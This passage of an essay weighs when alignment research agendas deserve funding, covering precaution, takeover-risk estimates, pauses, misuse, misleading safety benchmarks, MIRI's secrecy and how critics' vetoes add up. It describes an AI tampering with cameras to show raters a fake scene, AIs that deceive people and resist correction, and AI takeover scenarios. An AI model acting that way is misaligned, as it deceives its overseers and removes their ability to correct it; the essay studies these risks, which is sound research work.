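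The analysis is also about drug approval, which corresponds to relying on an alignment method rather than pursuing a research agenda. Regulators who are very strict about approval don't usually conclude that chemists should stop looking for new drugs.

American practice has moved towards Bayesian statistics, but not necessarily towards standards of proof that vary with the disease. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has draft guidance on using Bayesian methods to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. A company could follow it and still apply the same standard to every illness.

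### Whether precaution favours either side

Some people would object to weighing odds at all when the downside is this bad. The precautionary principle, which appears in many treaties and environmental laws, holds roughly that people should guard against serious harm even without proof that it will happen. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes several versions. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed when the potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Under the milder 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a serious or irreversible threat may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

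These versions of the precautionary principle have different implications for alignment research. Under the Charter's wording, researchers should not pursue an agenda whose dangers they don't fully understand. Under Rio's wording, the threat is unaligned AI, and alignment research looks like one of the measures governments should not postpone. Under Wingspread's, the implication depends on whether "the activity" means studying the agenda or building AGI.

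The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Strict drug regulation, for example, keeps some dangerous medicines from patients, but also some life-saving ones. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to versions restricted to catastrophes. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an activity, it also rules out the remedy, because someone can always describe a way the remedy might lead to a catastrophe.

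Many people find the strong principle a useful guide, even if it forbids everything. Sunstein explains this by how people think about risk, and two of the causes he proposes fit alignment well. One is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing what they have much more than failing to gain something. A disaster caused by a trusted method feels like a loss, whereas an unused method that would have prevented a disaster feels like a missed gain. The other is a belief that nature is benign and that things are safe until somebody interferes. In alignment, the corresponding belief is that q is high. This may be true, but people who have never thought about q are likely to assume it.

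Sunstein accepts that it can be sensible to pay a lot to avert a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. He objects only to treating precaution as a complete rule. Philosophers who defend the precautionary principle have tried to specify when it gives guidance.

Stephen Gardiner responds by restricting the precautionary principle. He defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under three conditions taken from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care fairly little about gains above the worst case that the cautious option guarantees, and face other options whose worst cases they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic, which rules out Manson's tactic of inventing a catastrophe for every remedy.

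The rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case explains well why many people want to stop building AGI altogether. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and a world without AGI might be tolerable, while a world with a hostile one would not be. The rule is much less help to someone deciding whether to fund research on debate. In the worst case, everyone dies whichever the funder chooses, either because a developer trusts a broken method that was funded or because a developer builds AGI without a working method. The rule would favour rejection only if rejection guaranteed something better, and declining to fund debate guarantees nothing about what AI companies do next.

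Daniel Steel argues that precaution must be consistent, so whatever standard of evidence justifies a precaution against one danger must also apply to the dangers of the precaution itself. If a plausible story about how debate could mislead people is enough to reject debate, a plausible story about how AGI could arrive without debate is enough to keep it. To choose between the two, people have to demand stronger evidence of harm and see whether it is stronger for one danger than for the other. Steel also asks for proportion, which includes choosing the precaution with fewer drawbacks when two work equally well. By that standard, a rule against early deployment is probably better than dropping the research.

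### Estimates of the baseline chance

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. One of the most pessimistic recent estimates comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

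Over three years, Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover is much higher, near 50% if laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", and that people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He gave this definition in a lecture in Toronto, where he also said he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon after it (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). At the same event, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that superintelligence is closer than people expected and nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

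A 10% risk over one year does not make q 90%, because the danger continues after that year. If the same risk recurred every year, the chance of getting through five years would be 59%, which is below the invented agenda's break-even point of 63%. The three-year figure is closer to what the formula requires, but Christiano's estimate assumes that laboratories do not take proactive steps. If they do, q is higher. Besides takeovers, q covers the risk that people use an obedient AI to do something terrible.

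A takeover risk near 50% would put q at about 50% or lower, and the invented agenda would then be worth pursuing even without the test. But the same interview also contains a reason for strictness. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Relying on one of them as it stands would therefore be justified only if q were below 50%. If an approach with a 50% chance of working passes the test described above, that chance rises to 82%, because 45% of all cases are good methods that pass and 10% are broken ones that pass. Christiano's numbers therefore support doing a lot of research and testing while placing very little trust in current approaches as they stand.

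Some people think q is much lower than 50%. The essay *Are you just pessimistic?* argues for this by comparison with a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. The chances of this aren't about even, even though one could fill a book with stories in which it happens and another with stories in which it doesn't. The prediction is so specific that it will come true only if the dominant forces in the world are aiming for it. The essay treats a good outcome from superintelligence as a similarly narrow target. Its critics can reply that nobody is aiming for purple whales, whereas developers are at least partly aiming for a good outcome, though how much that helps depends on how well they can aim.

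People should be less choosy about agendas when q, the chance of a good outcome without the agenda, is very low. If q is 5%, an agenda could be nineteen times as likely to produce a trusted broken method as a working one and still break even, ignoring the effort spent on it. Yet people who expect disaster are often the harshest critics of alignment research. Their position is consistent if they also think that s, the agenda's chance of producing a working method, is close to zero. They may think so because, as the purple whales example suggests, a method that reliably hits a tiny target is hard to find. In that case, the main problem with the research is wasted effort. Pessimism about the future justifies rejecting an agenda only if one is at least as pessimistic about the agenda.

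Other estimates of the danger are far lower. One from 2022 put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, but it predates most of the progress that worries Christiano. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was influenced partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Still, if 1.6% were right and there were no other dangers, q would be 98.4% and s/f would have to exceed about 60. Few alignment agendas could meet that standard, and the error-asymmetry argument would be roughly correct.

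The value of an agenda changes in proportion to q, so a funder who can't decide whose estimate of q to believe can average the estimates, provided that s and f are the same in each case. For example, if there is a 50% chance that q is 95% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, the funder can use 57.5%, and the invented agenda is worth 0.18 percentage points. But s and f probably differ between the two cases, because a q of 95% probably means that alignment is easy and most methods work, while a q of 20% probably means that alignment is hard and methods that look good tend to be broken.

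Suppose that s is 3.5% and f is zero in the easy case, while s is 0.5% and f is 2% in the hard case. The averages are still 2% and 1%, but the agenda now adds only 0.18 points in the easy case before subtracting effort, because most of its successes come when they are hardly needed. In the hard case its benefits and harms cancel exactly. The average gain is about 0.09 points, slightly less than the 0.1 points of effort, so the funder should reject an agenda that the simpler calculation approved. This supports strict critics. An agenda deserves credit mainly for what it could do if alignment turns out to be hard, and its successes on easy problems are weak evidence of that.

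### Raising the baseline chance with a pause

People can partly control the baseline chance. If developers could credibly stop for a while, missing a method would matter less, since researchers would have time to find another or rediscover the first. Suppose a pause would raise q from 50% to 70%. An agenda would then need s to be 2.3 times f rather than equal to it. The invented agenda, whose s is twice its f, would go from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 0.2. Worley's advice would be much better with such a pause than without one.

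Christiano's proposal shows how much depends on the word "credibly". Constantin reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If they waited until their systems became dangerous and then slowed down, an adversary could steal the models or the methods and race ahead. Such a slowdown might not raise q, or might even lower it by handing the lead to somebody less careful. Christiano thinks that fixing security would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. He believes a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, but concedes that few people share his view.

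A pause would also change the agendas. With more time, researchers could test methods more thoroughly, which lowers f, and could finish work that would otherwise have come too late, which raises s. At the q of 70% that follows the pause, the invented agenda is too risky to pursue without the test but worth 0.3 points with it. The pause itself is worth twenty points in this example, far more than any one agenda.

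Rejecting alignment agendas does not produce a pause, however, so critics cannot use the higher baseline chance, q, that a pause would bring. A critic who wants development to stop, and who rejects debate because humanity should take its time, is using the q of a world that has already stopped. Until development stops, the correct q is the lower one for a world in which companies keep building more powerful systems, with or without a method for aligning them.

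## How pursuing an agenda can itself do harm

Pursuing an agenda is less dangerous than relying on it, but some harms occur before anyone relies on a method. Misuse also becomes more likely if the method works.

The formula for an agenda's value leaves out the most direct of these harms because it assumes that an agenda that produces nothing leaves the baseline chance q unchanged. But the research might help somebody build dangerous systems sooner, which would lower q by some amount d even if it never produced a method. At a q of 50%, the invented agenda gained 0.4 percentage points, so a d of just over 0.4 points would cancel the gain. Most agendas have only a small chance of helping, so fairly small side effects can outweigh the expected benefit, and a critic doesn't have to show that an agenda is very dangerous.

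### Making AI more capable and easier to misuse

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that whether any kind of technical safety work helps depends on who uses it. When researchers get better at making AI systems do what people want, companies quickly use the advance to ship products and build tools for their own developers. An AI that follows its user's intentions can help write the code for an unsafe AGI, and methods for understanding a network's inner workings can show its developers how to improve it. Critch doesn't conclude that researchers should stop, and allows that faster progress is sometimes safer, for instance if a delay would let computing power accumulate that a later AGI could exploit all at once. Critch advises researchers to work out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it.

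Rejecting an agenda prevents this kind of spillover only if nobody else would do the same work. Companies want obedient products, and they would pay for most research on obedience even if every charitable funder refused. So the objection is weakest against agendas close to commercial practice, even though their spillovers are probably the largest, and stronger against unusual ideas that only a few people are working on.

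Alignment research could also enable misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that somebody who wants to seize power with an AGI needs it to carry out a long plan reliably, which a misaligned AGI would not do. A would-be dictator therefore needs successful alignment research. An aligned system serves the goals of some group, such as its developers or users, and alignment in itself does not protect people outside that group. In principle, the group could include everyone whose interests matter, and then the argument fails. In practice, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, the same techniques work for many different goals, so whoever controls the system later can use them to give it other goals.

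How easily people can misuse a technique depends on the access it requires. Representation engineering finds the internal pattern that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and inserts it into a model to change its behaviour. The same technique can make a model more dishonest, but only someone with access to the model's internal activity can use it. That could be the developers, a thief, or anyone if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Training on feedback requires only permission to train the model further, and a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method where a language model supplies the feedback in place of people, acknowledges that the method might make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

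Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. The experiments they cite test whether language models help people plan biological attacks, but don't show how much of the danger comes from alignment techniques and how much from capability. Two early studies found that a model made no significant difference to how viable the plans were, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that newer models gave some help. Some safety research may also avoid the problem. Work on robustness makes misuse harder by trying to keep a model's behaviour stable when users attempt to manipulate it, although a perfectly robust system with bad goals would also resist correction.

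The risk of misuse matters less when the outlook without the agenda is worse. If misuse of one working method in five led to a catastrophe, the invented agenda's gain would fall from 0.4 points to zero at a q of 50%, but only from 1.3 points to 0.9 at a q of 20%. Someone who thinks that misaligned AI will probably cause a disaster can reasonably accept some extra misuse to prevent it.

### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

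Research can also give people false confidence, and a poor test can hide the failure of any agenda judged by it. In 2024, developers could raise a model's score on many safety tests simply by making the model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how common this fault was.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. The capability score was the weighted combination of these results that varied most between models, known as the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and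 a negative one means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
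| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured capability about as well as tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues concluded that the same was true of around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

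Sometimes the choice of formula creates the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. For a model that always has the same confidence, it works out as:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

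A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always 85% confident is underconfident by ten percentage points, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.0575, because part of the Brier score shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on calibration.

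Ren and colleagues drew conclusions about agendas as well as tests. They suggested that if a safety property improves with capability anyway, researchers should work on problems that will persist, which is sensible if the test captures the property. But they also described much of the work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge) as repackaged capability research, partly because scores on two of its question sets rise with capability. Those scores measure how well a model answers hard questions. To test oversight, researchers would keep the model fixed and see whether people who can't answer the questions do better with the method than without it. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it is little evidence about whether oversight can work.

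The models in that study are long out of date, and later work supports a narrower complaint. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than greater scale alone would predict. So safety research can achieve things that capability research does not, and a good enough test can detect them.

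Good safety tests are still hard to find. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the headline measure gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

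Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model too weak to finish the task can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A developer who chose a model by either score could easily choose badly.

Even a flawless version of these tests would miss a lot. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks that people already understand, while two look for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Yu and colleagues' warning about unwarranted confidence seems right, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues trace an actual disaster to a misleading score. The remedy is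 also less drastic than rejecting research, since developers can use better tests and make more modest claims whichever agenda a method came from.

### Easy problems and the people who work on them

Even harmless research takes money and researchers' time. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

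Wentworth explains how this happens with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate, gets some small results, and continues. Funders can see Bob's results much more easily than they can judge whether those results matter, so the field gradually fills with people like Bob. Wentworth also thinks many researchers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and come up with a justification afterwards.

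Wentworth concedes that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes they are not, and several replies to it dispute this. One commenter notes that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are, so researchers who refuse to be distracted may spend years on the wrong one, and guesses that this has harmed the field about as much as easy problems have. Another argues that theory gives researchers little feedback about whether they are making practical progress. A third says that no theoretical result rules out debate, and that people give up on promising methods at the first apparent obstacle.

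Even if Wentworth is right about which problems matter, dropping debate would help only if Bob moved to something better, and Wentworth doubts that most people like Bob could. Wentworth estimates that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and wants the field to recruit such people instead of typical science undergraduates. The training programme MATS replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates, so existing recruits may be more experienced than Wentworth thinks. But if Wentworth's estimate is correct, then k, the good that Bob's effort would have done elsewhere, is small.

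Money and experienced mentors can move between agendas more easily than Bob can, so the argument supports a funder refusing its hundredth debate grant more than it supports everyone abandoning debate. Alice's story also counts against the argument, because she dropped a hard agenda after a few months without results. If funders become stricter and expect early results, more people will do what she did.

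### Secrecy as an alternative to rejection

An organisation that worries about spillovers can continue its research and keep the results to itself. MIRI tried this with a project it began in 2017 to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. It wanted a method that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its discoveries internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

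Soares thought it very difficult to predict whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic does each calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that people know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread discoveries like that widely. Probability theory doesn't enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that do. Publishing discoveries like that might speed up AI in ways that nobody could foresee.

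Secrecy was also meant to help MIRI's own researchers, who had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share and found that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism. He called these drawbacks substantial, but thought the research would go faster overall.

The project had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and many at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million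 that year, including on its other work.

MIRI's secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else. Because MIRI had not released the technical details, other researchers could not work out which of Soares's explanations was correct, or whether a different team should try again. They also had little chance to find a flaw in the theory while MIRI was still spending money on it. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since ambitious research often fails in public too. Nobody can say whether keeping the work secret prevented any harm.

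Secrecy can still be worthwhile when side effects are large. Suppose the invented agenda's side effects lower q by 0.6 points, for a net loss of about 0.2 points when q is 50%. Keeping the results private might cut the side effects to 0.2 points, but lower the chance of a working method from 2% to 1.8% because fewer people can contribute. The agenda would then have a net gain of about 0.1 points. But if fewer outsiders are looking for mistakes, f, the chance that developers trust a broken method, might also rise from 1% to 1.2%, which would cancel the gain.

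### When to drop an agenda and when to limit it

People should drop an agenda when the research itself does more harm than good and no limit on publication or use would change that. The clearest candidate is work that improves safety only by making a model more capable, at a company that puts each improvement into its products immediately, so that no one has a chance to hold the results back. An outside funder should not pay for that work as safety research, even if the company will do it anyway. Funders can also drop an agenda because the same people and money would do more good elsewhere, as long as they have a specific alternative in mind that those people can do.

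If a technique might speed up AI, the first response should be to limit publication. The limits should cover particular results with a foreseeable dangerous use, and should let some independent researchers see the work in confidence, so that it still gets the criticism MIRI expected to lose. For misuse, the natural response is to limit access. Securing a model's weights and restricting who can retrain it would keep most users from applying representation engineering or feedback training for their own purposes. These measures would not stop the developers, or a government that controls them, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put so much weight on governance, including outside risk assessments before a company deploys a system.

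False assurance is the weakest reason for dropping an agenda. A misleading score does harm when someone accepts it as grounds for releasing a model, so the rule should govern what evidence can justify a release. If the company abandoned the research, it would still have the same model, but one less way to find out what is wrong with it.

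## How critics screen agendas, and where the tests err

Many agendas lose support because critics decide they will not work, before anyone weighs their side effects. Nobody can try out a method on a superintelligence, so critics rely on thought experiments and comparisons with things people already understand. Their usual tests are sensible for deciding whether to trust a finished method, but less reliable for deciding what is worth researching.

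### Telling a story in which the plan fails

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) looks for a training method that never produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. For each method he considers, he tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces such an AI or becomes too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. If he finds one, he rules the method out. Thinking of stories takes less time than running experiments, and a method for which he could find no such story would have a good chance of working however future AI turns out.

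In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In his story of how this fails, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly takes over the cameras and shows a fake scene more pleasing than any real future. Christiano thought this failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. He still ruled the method out, because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

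This is a very strict test. Suppose a method has ten failure stories, each with an independent 5% chance of coming true. The method has about a 60% chance of avoiding all ten, but any one of the stories is enough to rule it out. That is reasonable if the aim is a method that works in the worst case, but it is a mistake to take "ruled out" to mean that the method will fail or that people should stop working on it. Christiano guessed that he had only a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passed, and wanted practical research to continue alongside the theory.

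Failure stories can also be wrong. One of Christiano's concerned imitative generalisation, which searches for explanations of data that people can understand. He imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom, so that describing what the atoms mean in human terms would make the explanation longer without improving its predictions. The search would then leave out the description people need. The story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. A critic who rejected the method because of this story would have done so for a bad reason. Christiano later found that a less extreme version of the story caused the same problem.

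Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how compelling a failure story has to be to rule out a method. People had objected years earlier that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the human helpers knew only one of them, and Shah asked why that had not been enough to make Christiano look elsewhere. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves otherwise, and that he had probably always had a failure story for amplification. He also saw no clean line between a big change to a method and a new method. So he uses the test to reject particular versions while he goes on developing the idea behind them. A funder who uses the same test to end a grant also withdraws support for developing the idea.

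### Asking whether a plan addresses the hardest part

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks most agendas avoid the real problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues that aiming an AGI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it, and that almost nobody works on the most central technical obstacles. Of these, Soares worries most about a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people then became clever enough to invent birth control.

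Soares asked whether each of about a dozen plans would help with this problem if it succeeded. Training an AI to be truthful did not pass, because it requires keeping a very capable AI aimed at some goal, which nobody knows how to do. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (concepts that very different minds would all find useful) passed, although Soares expected the research to fail.

Judging what an agenda would achieve separately from how likely it is to succeed is a strength, because a long shot can still pass. Soares also wanted more attempts, and would have started to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas on the hard part of alignment, even while doubting every one of those agendas.

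But the verdicts depend on the critic being right about what the hard part is. Christiano replied that he did not yet see the sharp left turn as a bottleneck, and Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. On Ngo's estimate, an agenda that is useless if Soares is right could still help in the other 80% of cases, though people may need it less there.

Critics also have to describe the agenda correctly, or it can fail this test because of a bad summary. Soares presented most of the plans as dialogues with imagined opponents, and warned that the real people would probably not endorse them. One of the researchers behind the truthfulness proposal replied that they had never offered it as a plan for solving the central problems. Stuart Armstrong, whose agenda concerns how an AI should extend its goals to new situations, said that Soares had picked a minor part of the method.

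### The exchange between Wentworth and his readers

Wentworth's own test, given in the discussion under *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (Wentworth, 2022), is whether a plan survives surprises. The post argues against funding nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. Such funding works like venture capital only if the bets are unrelated, and Wentworth thinks newcomers keep making the same ones. Wentworth guesses that about 75% of those from machine learning start with some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers take around five years to reach something plausibly useful.

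A reader called moridinamael worried that people reject ideas for being "not guaranteed to work", when they should reject only those that are guaranteed not to work. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field could end up with a collection of underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned because somebody found one way it might fail.

Wentworth accepted that this could happen in principle, but thought people mostly had that impression for two other reasons. First, they don't appreciate that a plan which isn't robust is "guaranteed to fail in practice", because a new field always contains surprises. When a critic describes a case where a plan fails, it usually stands for a broad class of failures, so newcomers miss the point when they answer that the case is unlikely. Second, they say nobody knows whether something will work when there is plenty of evidence about close analogues.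 That evidence is harder to explain than a formal experiment, and they mistake this difficulty for uncertainty.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, answered that reasoning correctly is very difficult without such experiments and still hard with them. He thought the field dismissed useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. For example, he said, nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI for making its user smile was bound to fail, rather than just a terrible idea that would probably fail.

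Wentworth replied that nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails, because the field has no settled theory yet, but that this matters little for decisions. On this view, if an idea looks unlikely to work, dismissing it and moving on has the highest expected value. One or two people might work on it to diversify the field's bets, but most should ignore it.

Wentworth is largely right about robustness, for the same reason that Worley preferred plans with fewer conditions. If each of twenty possible surprises has an independent 10% chance of breaking a plan, the plan has only a 12% chance of surviving them all. A newcomer who argues that each surprise is unlikely therefore hasn't answered the objection. But critics still have to show that their example represents a broad class, and that the plan can't be changed to cope with it. A finished system needs to be robust before anyone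 relies on it, but a research proposal often lacks robustness because achieving it is part of the proposed work.

Wentworth's claim about evidence is generally true, since nobody needs an experiment to reject a bridge made of paper, but it is hard to choose the right analogue. Soares compares training an AI with evolution, which gave people goals quite unlike what it selected for. Others prefer a comparison with how a person learns during a lifetime, which gives a more hopeful answer. Both sides have "enormous amounts" of evidence in Wentworth's sense, but that evidence doesn't settle which comparison to use. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods from conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. A dismissal that depends on an analogy is also conceptual work, so it deserves less confidence because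 it is harder to evaluate.

The last step, from "unlikely" to "ignore", is the weakest. Twenty unrelated ideas with a 3% chance each would give a 46% chance that at least one works, and somebody who dismissed each one as unlikely would lose that whole chance. Whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on what else the same people could do and how bad things look without it. Wentworth replies that one or two people keep working on each unlikely idea, which may be about the right number for many ideas. But nobody assigns those people. If each of two hundred researchers independently has a 1% chance of taking up an idea, two will do so on average, but there is a 13% chance that none will.

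### How vetoes add up

Even good critics can do a lot of damage if any one of them can end an agenda. Suppose that each critic wrongly finds a fatal flaw in a good agenda 10% of the time and correctly finds one in a bad agenda 50% of the time. These rates are invented, although studies of peer review have measured how reviewers err in other fields. If n critics judge independently and a single objection is enough for rejection, then:

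P(good agenda lost) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

P(bad agenda kept) = 0.5ⁿ

With three critics, the field loses 27% of its good agendas and keeps 12.5% of the bad ones. With ten, it loses 65% of the good ones and keeps 0.1% of the bad ones. If ten of every 100 agendas are good, three critics leave about seven good ones and eleven bad ones, while ten critics leave three or four good ones and almost certainly no bad ones. A company choosing a method to rely on needs the list left by ten critics, but that list is a poor guide to what to study because it omits most of the agendas that would have worked.

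Ten critics are still better than three if the field requires three separate objections before it drops an agenda, or if someone checks every objection. Suppose each critic wrongly rejects a good agenda 10% of the time and catches a bad one 50% of the time. If a checker throws out 80% of the mistaken objections and, by accident, 10% of the sound ones, those rates fall to 2% and 45%.

| Rule for dropping an agenda | Good agendas lost | Bad agendas kept |
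| --- | --- | --- |
| Any objection from three critics | 27% | 12.5% |
| Any objection from ten critics | 65% | 0.1% |
| At least three objections from ten critics | 7% | 5.5% |
| Any objection from ten critics that survives a check | 18% | 0.3% |

The last two rules make fewer errors of both kinds than the three-critic veto, even though no individual critic has improved. Worley's argument assumed that unless researchers become better judges, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Checking is probably the better of the two for alignment, because one sound proof that an idea can't work should outweigh any number of people who failed to notice the problem.

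### Critics who share their mistakes

Real critics read the same essays and talk to each other. If ten critics all repeat one person's verdict, the field loses 10% of its good agendas and keeps 50% of the bad ones, just as it would with a single critic. If they copy a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the field loses 38% of the good agendas and keeps 25% of the bad ones. Copying therefore saves some good agendas that ten independent critics would have vetoed, but it removes most of the benefit of having ten critics.

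It also makes objections look stronger than they are. At these rates, an objection is five times as likely against a bad agenda as against a good one, so someone who started at even odds should be 83% sure that the agenda is bad after hearing one objection. Ten independent objections would multiply the odds by nearly ten million, but ten copies of one objection leave the figure at 83%. An outsider may not be able to tell the two situations apart.

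A single mistaken belief can also lead critics to reject many good agendas at once. If three good agendas each face an independent 10% chance of wrongful rejection, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If all three rejections would depend on the same mistaken belief, that chance is 10%. The average number lost is the same, but the field is a hundred times as likely to lose all three.

Wentworth's training programme included an exercise in which participants learned to predict what Wentworth or Eliezer Yudkowsky would say about their plans. Several of Wentworth's readers worried about this. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out that the standard reason for dismissing an idea may itself be flawed, and that a newcomer will find it easier to question that reason in a paper than when a mentor gives it in person. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought that too many people had learned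 to imagine Yudkowsky's advice, and that this had probably harmed the field on average by making them think in a crude version of his terms.

Wentworth answered that the exercise was meant to keep the mentor's opinions separate from the participants' own. Wentworth gives mentees little feedback on the substance of their ideas, and prefers that they look for holes with their peers. Several times when Wentworth disagreed with one participant, the participant replied that the imaginary Wentworth had said the same, which suggests that the participant could predict the objection without accepting it. This is some evidence that the method can work, but it comes from the person who designed it and concerns a single participant. The original complaint was that newcomers' ideas are too alike, and if they all learn the same two critics' objections, their rejections could easily become alike as well.

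The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the opposite problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges separately whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic, so it happens more often than it should. The problem gets worse as the number of people grows. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone.

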